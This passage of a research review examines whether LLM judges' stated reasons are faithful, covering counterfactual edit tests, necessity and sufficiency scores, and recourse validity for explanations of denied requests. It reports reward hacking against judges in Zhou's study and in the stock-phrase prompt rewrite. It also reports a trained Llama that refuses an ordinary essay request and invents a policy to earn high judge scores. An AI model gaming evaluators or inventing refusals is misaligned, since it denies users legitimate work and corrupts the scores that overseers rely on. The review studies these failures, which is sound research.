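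Another way to separate the roles is to change who gives the feedback. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied models that repeatedly corrected their own translations, and measured how far the models' ratings of their own work differed from a separate measure of quality. This self-bias grew over the rounds, but accurate feedback from an external model reduced it. The drift reading predicts that result, but so does the simpler explanation that better feedback led to better translations, and the comparison can't separate the two.

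Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the effect of context on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, by having it look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, a second review scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 21.7% in the conversation that had produced the work. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh session. The study measured error detection, not score inflation, so it provides little evidence about how strongly newer models would drift in an essay loop.

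### Scores without reasons

If a loop can raise scores just as well without written reasons, a gain is poor evidence that the reasons mattered. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this, using translation. It varies the supporting detail the translator receives while keeping the score, main problem and recommendation the same, which can show whether the detail matters. But even the shortest feedback includes the main problem, so the translator never receives the score alone.

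Other loops use no written reasons. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model edited arguments for eleven rounds, until the share of them that a classifier accepted as appropriate stopped changing. Scores for fluency and human-likeness each fell by about 0.3 from the first round to the last.

Training against a judge's verdicts can have a similar effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to produce answers to school mathematics problems that the same model, acting as judge, would accept as correct. The judge had no reference answer, and the training used only its verdicts. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, so the size of the gap does not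 carry over to capable models working normally.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges from other model families. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, while Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. A fresh judge, even one from another family, may therefore still give inflated scores. It can rule out drift within a conversation, but it may share the original judge's poor standard.

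Selection alone, without training, can widen the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate. When Zhou picked the program a judge rated highest from 16 candidates, that gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59. A revise loop that writes many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one carries the same risk, so its results should cover the average draft as well as the best one.

These cases fit neither of the two readings of the essay study. The standard was poor, but the author found its weakness by trial and error, not through written reasoning. Wahi describes an example from practice in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The new instructions told the model to wrap its explanations in stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding defects. If the judge had attributed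 its verdicts to the quality of the argument, that explanation would have been unfaithful, and the score would still have risen.

### Training against judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to fool. The researchers used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the stronger judge's reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then used each small judge to train other models to answer users' requests, with the judge's scores as the only reward.

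Models trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges got high scores from both their judges and gpt-oss-120b. Their gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, as if the models had discovered a trick.

When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this strategy did not stop it from working.

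The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's outputs to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed this small model just behind OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 had not taken part in any shared conversation either, so the result came from a weakness common to several judges, not from drift between an author and its own judge.

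The result most relevant to faithfulness comes from reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning. Models trained against these judges got inflated scores from them but not from gpt-oss-120b. Yet among 4-billion-parameter judges, those trained with the reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers only slightly more (85.9) than those trained without it (85.1). Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised agreement to 89.7, but models trained against that judge also failed to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

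The stronger judge's reasoning therefore seems to have carried information about its scoring, including the scoring's weaknesses, that its scores and rubrics did not. This is some evidence that the reasoning faithfully described a poor standard. The evidence is indirect, because a small judge could learn the stronger judge's general habits from thousands of examples even if the reasoning about any one answer misstated the reason for that score.

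## Changing one named factor at a time

When an editor rewrites a text freely, many things change at once, so it is rarely clear which change raised the score. A narrower test changes only one factor named in the reasoning and has the evaluator judge the text again. For example, if the stated reason for a low score was weak evidence, the experimenter might replace one unreliable source with a reliable one. This tests whether the factor was necessary for the verdict. To test whether it was sufficient, the experimenter keeps the factor and removes the other information that can vary.

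*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses such tests to define faithfulness. It changes one detail of a prompt, then records whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the detail. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions a detail that changed the decision or omits one that did not. An experimenter who changes factors one at a time can also test factors that the reasoning left out, which a revise loop cannot do.

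### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (*Necessary or Sufficient?*, 2026) ran both tests at the bank BNY, using two tasks whose inputs divide into separate factors, with 100 cases per task. In the advice task, a model reads an invented client profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and picks the best of 13 financial advisers. In the monitoring task, the model acts as an evaluator, reading a possible chatbot prompt and rating its risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines a harmless request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity, personal data or a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules).

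With every answer, the model ranked the three factors that had influenced it most, using names from a fixed list. When models could name factors in their own words, 93% of the ranked positions in the advice task changed on a repeat of the same question, compared with 24% with the list. Much of the change was paraphrase, but an experimenter has to know which factor a phrase refers to before changing that factor.

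For each factor, the researchers then computed two scores:

- **Necessity score:** the share of trials in which changing only this factor changed the answer.
- **Sufficiency score:** the share of trials in which keeping this factor and removing the others preserved the answer.

In the advice task, the researchers changed a field by giving it the most different valid value, and removed the others by marking all 17 as unknown. In the monitoring task, they deleted segments but always kept the harmless request. Each score came from three trials, and a one-point change in the risk rating counted as a changed answer.

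In an invented example, a prompt containing a jailbreak attempt, profanity and a request for illegal advice gets a 5. Without the profanity, the prompt still gets a 5 in all three trials, so profanity has a necessity score of 0. Without the request for illegal advice, it gets 4, 4 and 5, so the request has a necessity score of 0.67. When the request is the only risky segment, the prompt gets a 4 every time, so the request has a sufficiency score of 0. The request would help explain the 5 but would not be enough to produce it alone.

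The study covered eight models, although four of them were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning. The others were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Measure, averaged over the eight models | Advice | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
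| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Each correlation measures how closely the model's order of the three factors matches the order of their measured scores. With no ties, a perfect order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, a full reversal gives −1, and guessing averages 0. A model that ordered the factors perfectly in 35% of cases and guessed in the rest would have a mean of about 0.35. The correlations varied widely between models. In the monitoring task, Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of 0.014 with necessity, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.755 with sufficiency.

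Models did somewhat better at choosing factors than at ranking them. In the advice task, changing the first factor that a model cited changed its choice of adviser in 73% of trials, so the top reason was usually a real one. The figure fell to 58% for the second factor and 48% for the third, both well below the 70% for the strongest factor that the model didn't cite.

### How bad are the omissions?

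The 58% omission rate in the advice task is a harsh measure because it compares the highest-scoring of 15 uncited fields with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones. With only three trials per score, some uncited field will score higher by luck. Pawar and colleagues also compared the three cited fields, whose necessity scores averaged 0.584, with the three highest-scoring uncited fields, which averaged 0.561. The cited fields did reasonably well, since picking uncited fields for their high scores inflates the uncited average. The models seem to have cited three real reasons and left out others that were about as real.

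The lower rates in the monitoring task are partly due to its design. A prompt has at most four risky segments, so a model that cites three leaves out at most one. The more telling result is that models cited jailbreak attempts most often, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. A reviewer who relied on the citations would overestimate how much the ratings depended on jailbreak attempts.

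The strength of the edit also affects the result. In a separate check on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced the top-cited risk with a segment from a different category, which changed the rating in 71% of trials. Replacing it with another example of the same risk changed the rating in 31% of trials, which is a rough guide to how often rewording alone can change a rating. In the main monitoring experiment, deleting the third-cited risk changed the rating in only 22% of trials. The last two figures come from different sets of models and cases, but they suggest that many third-place citations had little effect beyond what rewording would produce.

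In a related test, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people and other models predict a model's answers to changed questions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the questions. A necessity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the edit behind it.

More reasoning reduced omissions on GPT-5.4 but did not steadily improve the ranking:

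| GPT-5.4 reasoning | Omissions on sufficiency, advice | Omissions on sufficiency, monitoring | Correlation with necessity, advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 |

The instructions are unlikely to explain the remaining errors. Pawar and colleagues told each model to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would determine it. They also tried prompts that made the model simulate such changes or criticise and revise its own ranking, but none consistently helped.

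Different models also tended to cite the same factors for the same case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two models' top three factors was 0.676 for advice and 0.729 for monitoring. This could be because the models drew partly on a shared sense of what ought to matter to such a decision, or because they all decided in much the same way.

### Inferring the real driver from many choices

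Pawar and colleagues measured each factor's effect on one case at a time. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) instead inferred what influenced a model's choices from thousands of them, then compared the result with the model's own account. Each problem offers two options, such as two drugs, described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. Each option is better on at least one attribute, so every choice involves a trade-off. The model picks an option and names the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The study covered three themes (drugs, public policies and software) and tested four small or mid-sized models, each with and without extended reasoning.

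For each model and theme, the researchers fitted an equation to the choices on 400 training problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute, from −2 to 2, and β is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. The attribute's contribution is βd. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the equation predicts or, in some analyses, to the option the model chose.

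Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.6 for adherence and 0.4 for durability (invented numbers), with no constant. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two better on adherence, and one worse on both safety and durability. The contributions are 1.5, 1.2, −0.9 and −0.4, which add up to 1.4 and give A an 80% chance of being preferred. Efficacy is the inferred driver, but adherence is close behind, so a model that named adherence would be only slightly wrong.

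The equations predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute the model named matched the inferred driver in only 61.0% of cases. Some of the mismatches were near-ties like the one in the example. The stated and inferred drivers disagreed 42% of the time when the top two contributions were closest, and 11% when they were furthest apart. Models also rarely named an obviously irrelevant attribute. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, models cited the packaging in about 0.3% of cases.

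An inferred driver could still be an artefact of the equation, so Freedman and Toni changed attributes directly in three of their settings, using GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B without extended reasoning. They tested both the stated and the inferred driver in the 314 cases where the two differed.

| Change to one attribute | Choice changed, inferred driver | Choice changed, stated driver |
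|---|---|---|
| Removed from both options | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The inferred driver clearly predicted the model's choices better than the stated driver did. The stated driver still appears to have had some effect, but part of that third may be noise. Across all the settings, two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time when the researchers reordered the options and attributes or asked again. That comparison is rough, because it pools more models and includes the reordering, but it suggests that the model would sometimes have changed its choice even if the attributes had stayed the same.

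These cases also show how a revise loop can seem to confirm the wrong explanation. Editing the attribute the model named would have changed its choice about a third of the time, and each change would have looked like evidence for the explanation. Yet a different attribute, which the model had not named, usually had a larger effect.

Freedman and Toni also asked a fresh instance of the same model to score how decisive each attribute was, without telling it what the first instance had chosen. The attribute it scored highest matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute the first instance named. Making the choice apparently gave the first instance no advantage in explaining it.

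### Edits that flip a model's own answer

In both studies, the researchers decided what to change. Another approach is to ask the model for an edit that would change its answer, which it should be able to produce if it can identify what the answer depends on. In their 2025 study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues judged such edits by two standards. An edit is valid if it flips the prediction when a fresh instance of the model reads the edited input, and minimal if no smaller edit would flip it.

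Minimality is normally impossible to check, because nobody can try every possible edit to a text. The researchers got around this by using tiny worlds that they could list in full: 1,920 people described by age and education, 1,600 houses, and 1,936 heart patients. They asked each of seven models for a prediction on every entry, which located the exact boundary between its two answers. The distance between two entries is the average, over all features, of the difference divided by that feature's range. The excess distance is then

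distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest entry that flips the answer

A perfect edit has an excess distance of 0, and a score of 1 would mean overshooting by the full width of the dataset.

A model might price a 3,000-square-foot house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors below $1.5 million, but change its answer if the area alone rose to 5,000 square feet. Area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so that edit covers 2,000/9,500 of one feature's range, and averaging over the four features gives a distance of 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64. This edit is valid, but its excess distance is 0.59, and it doesn't show that 2,000 more square feet would have been enough.

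OpenAI's o3 shows the trade-off clearly.

| Data | Valid, free edit | Excess distance, free edit | Valid, smallest edit requested | Excess distance of valid edits, smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

The other models followed the same pattern. The drop from 97% to 36% mentioned earlier is in the average validity of all seven models on the income data. Most of the small edits stopped short of the boundary, but those that flipped the answer were close to it. Across all models and datasets, the edit was exactly the smallest possible 2.9% of the time with free edits and 14.9% of the time when the models were asked for the smallest edit.

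Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failed edits. The boundary was stable enough to find, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The arithmetic was also manageable, since the models with extended reasoning picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time. The models probably failed because they did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers examined 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to do so. Instructing the model to make such predictions raised its validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

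More capable models were not clearly better at this task, but *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their own decisions. It also found that edits guided by a rationale were smaller and closer to the evidence that people would pick, but changed the decision less often. Judging an evaluator's reasons by how sensible they look can therefore be misleading.

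### What a large rewrite hides

A revise loop that reports only the gain in score measures something like validity but not distance. Suppose an evaluator gives an essay a 4 and attributes the low score to weak evidence. The editor adds twelve sources, doubles the length of the analysis and rewrites the conclusion, and the essay then gets an 8. The scores don't show how much of this revision was needed. Two good sources might have been enough, or the longer analysis might have raised the score to 8 without any new sources.

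Making the changes in stages and having a fresh instance of the evaluator score each stage would work better than asking the editor for the smallest possible change, since such edits often fall short. If the score jumps when the sources are added and does not change afterwards, the complaint about evidence looks much more credible. The result could depend on the order of the changes, so it would be worth trying more than one order.

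*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) offers evidence that success alone is a poor test of feedback. In its method, a language model edits a text until a classifier changes the text's label, for example from a positive film review to a negative one. After each failed attempt, the model gets feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a list of the words that most affected the label. Compared with three earlier methods, this one raised the rate of successful label changes by 78.8% on average, while similarity to the original text fell by only 4.95%.

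With OLMo2-7B, a small editing model, the loop flipped the topic label of 74.2% of news articles in a control with no feedback. The rate rose to 80.2% when the editor got the words that SHAP, a standard attribution method, picked out as important, and to 79.4% in a second control, where it got a random list of words. On one version of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, random words did better than SHAP's, at 67.2% against 58.7%. A researcher who looked only at success rates might have mistaken the random words for the real reasons for the label.

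Edit size separated good feedback from bad more clearly than flip rate did. Pointing the editor to the most important words rather than the least important raised the flip rate by about 1% on average but reduced the amount of editing by 11%. The classifier was BERT, an older model that returns a label without reasons, so the experiment did not test an evaluator's explanations. But the same comparison would suit a revise loop. If an evaluator's reasoning is faithful, an editor given that reasoning should need smaller changes to achieve the same gain than an editor given swapped reasoning.

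### Evaluators that miss small changes in meaning

When the judged text is prose, an evaluator may not respond to a small edit even when the edit matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scientific claims that went further than their evidence. It defines two measures. Invariance is how often the evaluator's verdict stays the same when an edit keeps the meaning. Sensitivity is how often the evaluator's verdict changes when an edit changes the correct verdict.

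Invariance and sensitivity are useful only when measured together, because an evaluator can get a perfect invariance score by giving every text the same verdict, or a perfect sensitivity score by changing its verdict after any edit. Similarly, if changing a named factor changes the verdict 30% of the time, that necessity score is informative only if harmless edits of a similar size change the verdict much less often.

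The researchers had seven evaluators grade each claim and set the cut-off between verdicts so that invariance was at least 0.90 for every evaluator. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive (0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the least (0.093). All seven were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest evaluators of late 2026 may well do better.

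Sensitivity also depended on the kind of overstatement. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the wording, for example by deleting "may". The evaluators detected 38.3% of the changes in scope and 26.2% of the changes in strength. All seven detected changes in scope more often, though for one the difference was close to zero. They detected the removal of a hedge least often, at 21.0%.

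These differences had little to do with how much text changed. Strengthening a quantifier, such as turning "some" into "all", typically changed a sentence's length by 3% and altered the verdict 44.5% of the time. Deleting the conditions under which a result held changed the length by 13% and altered the verdict 37.9% of the time. Counting edited words is therefore a poor way to tell whether a revision made only a minimal change to what affects the verdict.

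Chen and colleagues did not collect the evaluators' reasons, so they did not measure faithfulness, but their results make a null result in a single-factor test harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator objects that a claim is too confident, an editor restores the missing "may", and the score does not change. The objection may have been unfaithful, or the score may be too coarse to reflect such a small repair. The objection could also be a true reason that had no effect of its own because another fault kept the score low. Repairing several overconfident claims at once would help with the coarse score, but it would require a larger edit.

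### Holding everything else fixed

Pawar and colleagues could delete a segment, and Freedman and Toni could change a table entry, without disturbing the rest of the input. Ordinary prose is harder to edit this way. Chen and colleagues asked three people to compare 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. A majority judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim did so. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve the meaning were usable.

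The worst problems came from edits that made sentences longer. A model asked to add harmless padding kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67.4% of the pairs in the first batch, most readers thought one sentence claimed more than the other. Telling the model to stop did not work, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%. Even then, one of the three readers often thought a clause explaining a term changed what the sentence claimed, and the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from the study.

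It is hard to test whether an evaluator rewards or punishes length, because adding 500 words to an essay without changing its content is probably impossible. A change in the score could come from what those words say. It would help to make several different edits for the same factor and to have people check them without knowing their purpose. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite, which compares two edited versions with each other, would remove some of the side effects of editing.

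A test can also keep the text fixed and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with answers to health questions by reversing the meaning of the evaluator's criterion. An answer that satisfies "recommends seeing a doctor", for example, should fail "does not recommend seeing a doctor". The evaluator correctly changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, despite a manual check. But such errors would have to be very common to explain failure rates of 83% and 68%. If a verdict stays the same after a true reversal, an explanation that cites the criterion does not give a necessary reason for that verdict.

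## Decisions whose true reasons can be computed

Experimenters who change one factor at a time must infer a verdict's real reasons from the model's responses. When a decision follows written rules, a program can check every possible case and list the reasons exactly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) used such rule systems to test language models' explanations of denied requests. The results help show how a revise loop can fail even when the reasoning is right.

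### Two bars to public housing

eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets two separate bars to public housing. An agency may not rent a unit to a family with net assets above $100,000, a limit that rises with inflation. It also may not rent one to a family that owns a suitable home and has the right to live in it and sell it. There are exceptions, for example if the family is already offering the home for sale.

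In Arunkumar's example, a family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit, which ruled out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still turn it down because of the home.

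The denial is overdetermined, since each fact is sufficient for it and neither is necessary.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call such facts causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis built his theory on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. When several assassins shoot a victim at once, the death does not depend on any single shot. Lewis thought people have no clear intuitions about these cases, so he did not use them to test his theory.

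Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, do count such factors as causes, but give each a degree of responsibility:

1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the housing family, removing either bar makes the other decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. A value of 1/2 seems fair for an explanation that names only the assets, because it gives a real reason but only part of what the family needs to know.

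### When changing the named facts can work

Recourse is the ability to get a different decision by changing one's situation. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) begins with a woman whose loan application an automated system refused. She needs to know why and how she could get a different answer. Arunkumar's measure, recourse validity, applies this idea to the facts a written explanation cites.

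Let x be the denied request, and let D be the rule system, which returns ALLOW or DENY. Some facts describe what the person is asking for, such as the type of student grant. These goal facts stay fixed, because changing them would mean asking for something else. Let Δ be the other facts that the explanation cites as reasons. The explanation is recourse-valid if

D(y) = ALLOW for at least one request y that differs from x only in Δ

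A reason, in the exact sense, is a set of facts that, given the goal, forces the denial whatever the other facts are, and that contains no unnecessary facts. The housing family has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. Arunkumar's proposition is that, if the goal alone does not force the denial, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every reason.

The first half of the proof covers the case where the cited facts miss one reason entirely. Any change to the cited facts alone leaves that reason in place, and it still forces a denial.

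If no change to the cited facts can reverse the denial, the facts that the person leaves alone are enough to force it. Keeping the goal fixed, we can go through these facts and drop each one that the denial does not need. The facts that remain form a reason that contains none of the cited facts, so the explanation has missed a reason. So if an explanation misses no reason, some change to the facts it cites will reverse the denial.

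An explanation that names only one reason can still be recourse-valid if the reasons overlap. Suppose a library refuses entry to non-members who owe a fine and to non-members under 18. A 17-year-old non-member who owes a fine is refused for two reasons, and both include her lack of membership. An explanation that cites only her fine and her lack of membership is recourse-valid, because joining would remove both reasons.

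Recourse can be harder when the person's goal has to stay the same. One of Arunkumar's systems rejects requests to run certain software containers with special privileges, unless the request is an update to an existing one. Someone who could change any part of the request could avoid rejection by asking for an update, whatever else was wrong with it. Someone who wants a new container can't do that, and must fix every container that breaks the rule.

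The proposition restates an older theorem, as Arunkumar acknowledges. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) relate the smallest sets of facts that force a decision to the smallest sets whose change could reverse it. Each set of one kind contains at least one fact from every set of the other kind. Any fact in a set of the first kind also appears in some set of the second kind. So if all facts can change, a correctly named fact is always part of some minimal fix, though other facts may have to change too. The housing family's only fix, for example, involves both the assets and the home.

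### What single changes can find

An exact answer key also makes it possible to measure how well changing one fact at a time recovers a true reason. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GlassGate, a synthetic policy that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to send an email. Ten facts describe each request, which allows 124,416 possible requests. For 52% of these, the decision has more than one reason. The researchers changed each fact to every other possible value and cited the facts whose change flipped the decision. This recovered an exact reason in only 52% of test cases.

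The method fails because changing a fact alone can flip the decision only if that fact belongs to every reason. The cited facts therefore make up a complete reason only when the decision has just one reason. When the reasons share no facts, as in the housing case, the method finds none.

A deletion procedure always finds an exact reason for a GlassGate decision in ten checks. It starts with all ten facts and drops each in turn if the rest still force the decision. However, it finds only one of the reasons, and each check must establish with certainty that no combination of the dropped facts could change the outcome. A program can do that for a small rule system, but nobody can do it for an evaluator that reads essays.

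### How well models explained the denials

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to documents, code and computing clusters, and three cover US eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each set describes a request with 5 to 10 facts, and the largest has 5,376 possible requests. From each set, Arunkumar drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420.

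Twenty models, from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then explained the denials. The nine largest explained only the denials that had several reasons. The standard prompt contained the request, the decision and the rules, with an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. With several versions of the prompt and five answers to each, the models produced 141,750 explanations.

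Another model, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts cited as reasons in each explanation, and a program worked out whether changing them could help. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the verdict on recourse was the same in 95% of cases. Arunkumar was the only annotator, but the main differences in the results are much too large for errors at this rate to explain.

Most of the problem can be predicted from the rules alone. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of denials with several true reasons have no single reason that gives recourse. In the seventh, which controls access to code, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so any one of them gives recourse. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not show how many real applicants have several reasons for denial.

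Arunkumar's central test was whether naming a true reason predicts recourse. The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a check for a true reason ranks an explanation that gives recourse above one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. On denials with one reason, the AUROC was 0.93 for the 11 smaller open models. On denials with several reasons, it was 0.49, both for those models and across all 20 models. The exception was the system with a shared fact, where it was 0.78 for the smaller models.

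Of the 17,859 explanations that included every fact of at least one reason, 37% still gave no recourse. Explanations that fully covered only one reason gave recourse 49% of the time, about the same as the 48% for those that fully covered none. The rate was 75% for explanations that fully covered two or more. An explanation that fully covers no reason can still give recourse by mentioning one fact from each reason.

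All 11 smaller open models did worse than randomly picking the same number of facts from those that belonged to at least one reason, partly because the models sometimes cited irrelevant facts. But an explanation that describes one reason thoroughly also uses up its facts on that reason, while a random selection is more likely to include facts from each.

Recourse became rarer as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the percentage of explanations that gave it.

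| Reasons for the denial | Smaller open models | Smaller open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with extended reasoning | Five frontier models | Fewest facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 97 | 99 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 71 | 92 | 98 | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 43 | 76 | 84 | 4.5 |

The last row is based on only 34 denials. More reasoning helped some models with these cases but not others. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%. The short format seems to be a minor cause, since removing the sentence limit from the request for every rule added at most 12 percentage points on three of the smaller models.

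Asking for every rule behind the denial raised recourse by 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking what the person would need to change did not help the three smaller models given that prompt. In a revise loop, asking the evaluator for every reason is therefore probably better than asking it for advice.

When models name only one of several true reasons, they tend to choose the same one. Arunkumar tested this on GlassGate, telling the models in the prompt that the order of the rules had no meaning. Three open models agreed on the reason they named most often in 73% to 82% of cases, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Each of five open models most often named a rule against writing to unknown web domains. When Arunkumar moved that rule to the middle of the list, two of the three models tested still named it most often. The models seem to have picked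 whatever stood out. So a second evaluator giving the same reason as the first is little evidence that no other reason exists.

### Asking a judge about the reasons or the result

Arunkumar also had three models judge the explanations. Each judge saw the case, the rules and one explanation, and rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the named facts would work, and its overall quality. The table shows how well each rating identified explanations that gave recourse, measured by AUROC over 2,800 explanations per judge.

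| Judge | Reasons are true | Changing them would work | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The computed check had shown that even perfect answers to the question about truth would predict recourse poorly. The judges also answered that question badly. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5, and their ratings barely differed between explanations that named a true reason and those that did not. The quality ratings scored high partly because the judges had answered the question about results just before. When GPT-6 Luna rated the quality of the same explanations in a separate call, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

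Asking a judge about the result works only if the judge can figure out the result, and Qwen3.8-27B mostly could not. Arunkumar could tell the strong judges from the weak one because the program supplied the right answers. Essays have no such answer key, so a researcher would have to revise the text and score it again.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) provides independent evidence that evaluators struggle to notice missing reasons. Six models applied written rules to cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trades. On average, 40.2% of their correct decisions came with a justification that omitted a required ground or got one wrong. The best of 17 existing evaluators distinguished complete from incomplete justifications with an average AUROC of only 0.58, and a model trained for the task reached 0.69. Human reviewers agreed with only 84.2% of a sample of the labels,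 but labeling errors are unlikely to account for results so close to guessing.

### Advice applied as written

Recourse validity is a lenient test because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision. An explanation can pass without telling the person which change to make. For example, the young library visitor could act on her explanation by paying the fine, and the library would still refuse her.

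To measure this gap, Arunkumar had three smaller models tell the person what to change, then ran the rules with exactly those changes. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% led to approval. Between 25% and 34% were recourse-valid, and their advice worked only 59% to 64% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the other explanations. The exact rates are uncertain because a model read the proposed changes from the text and nobody checked that step by hand.

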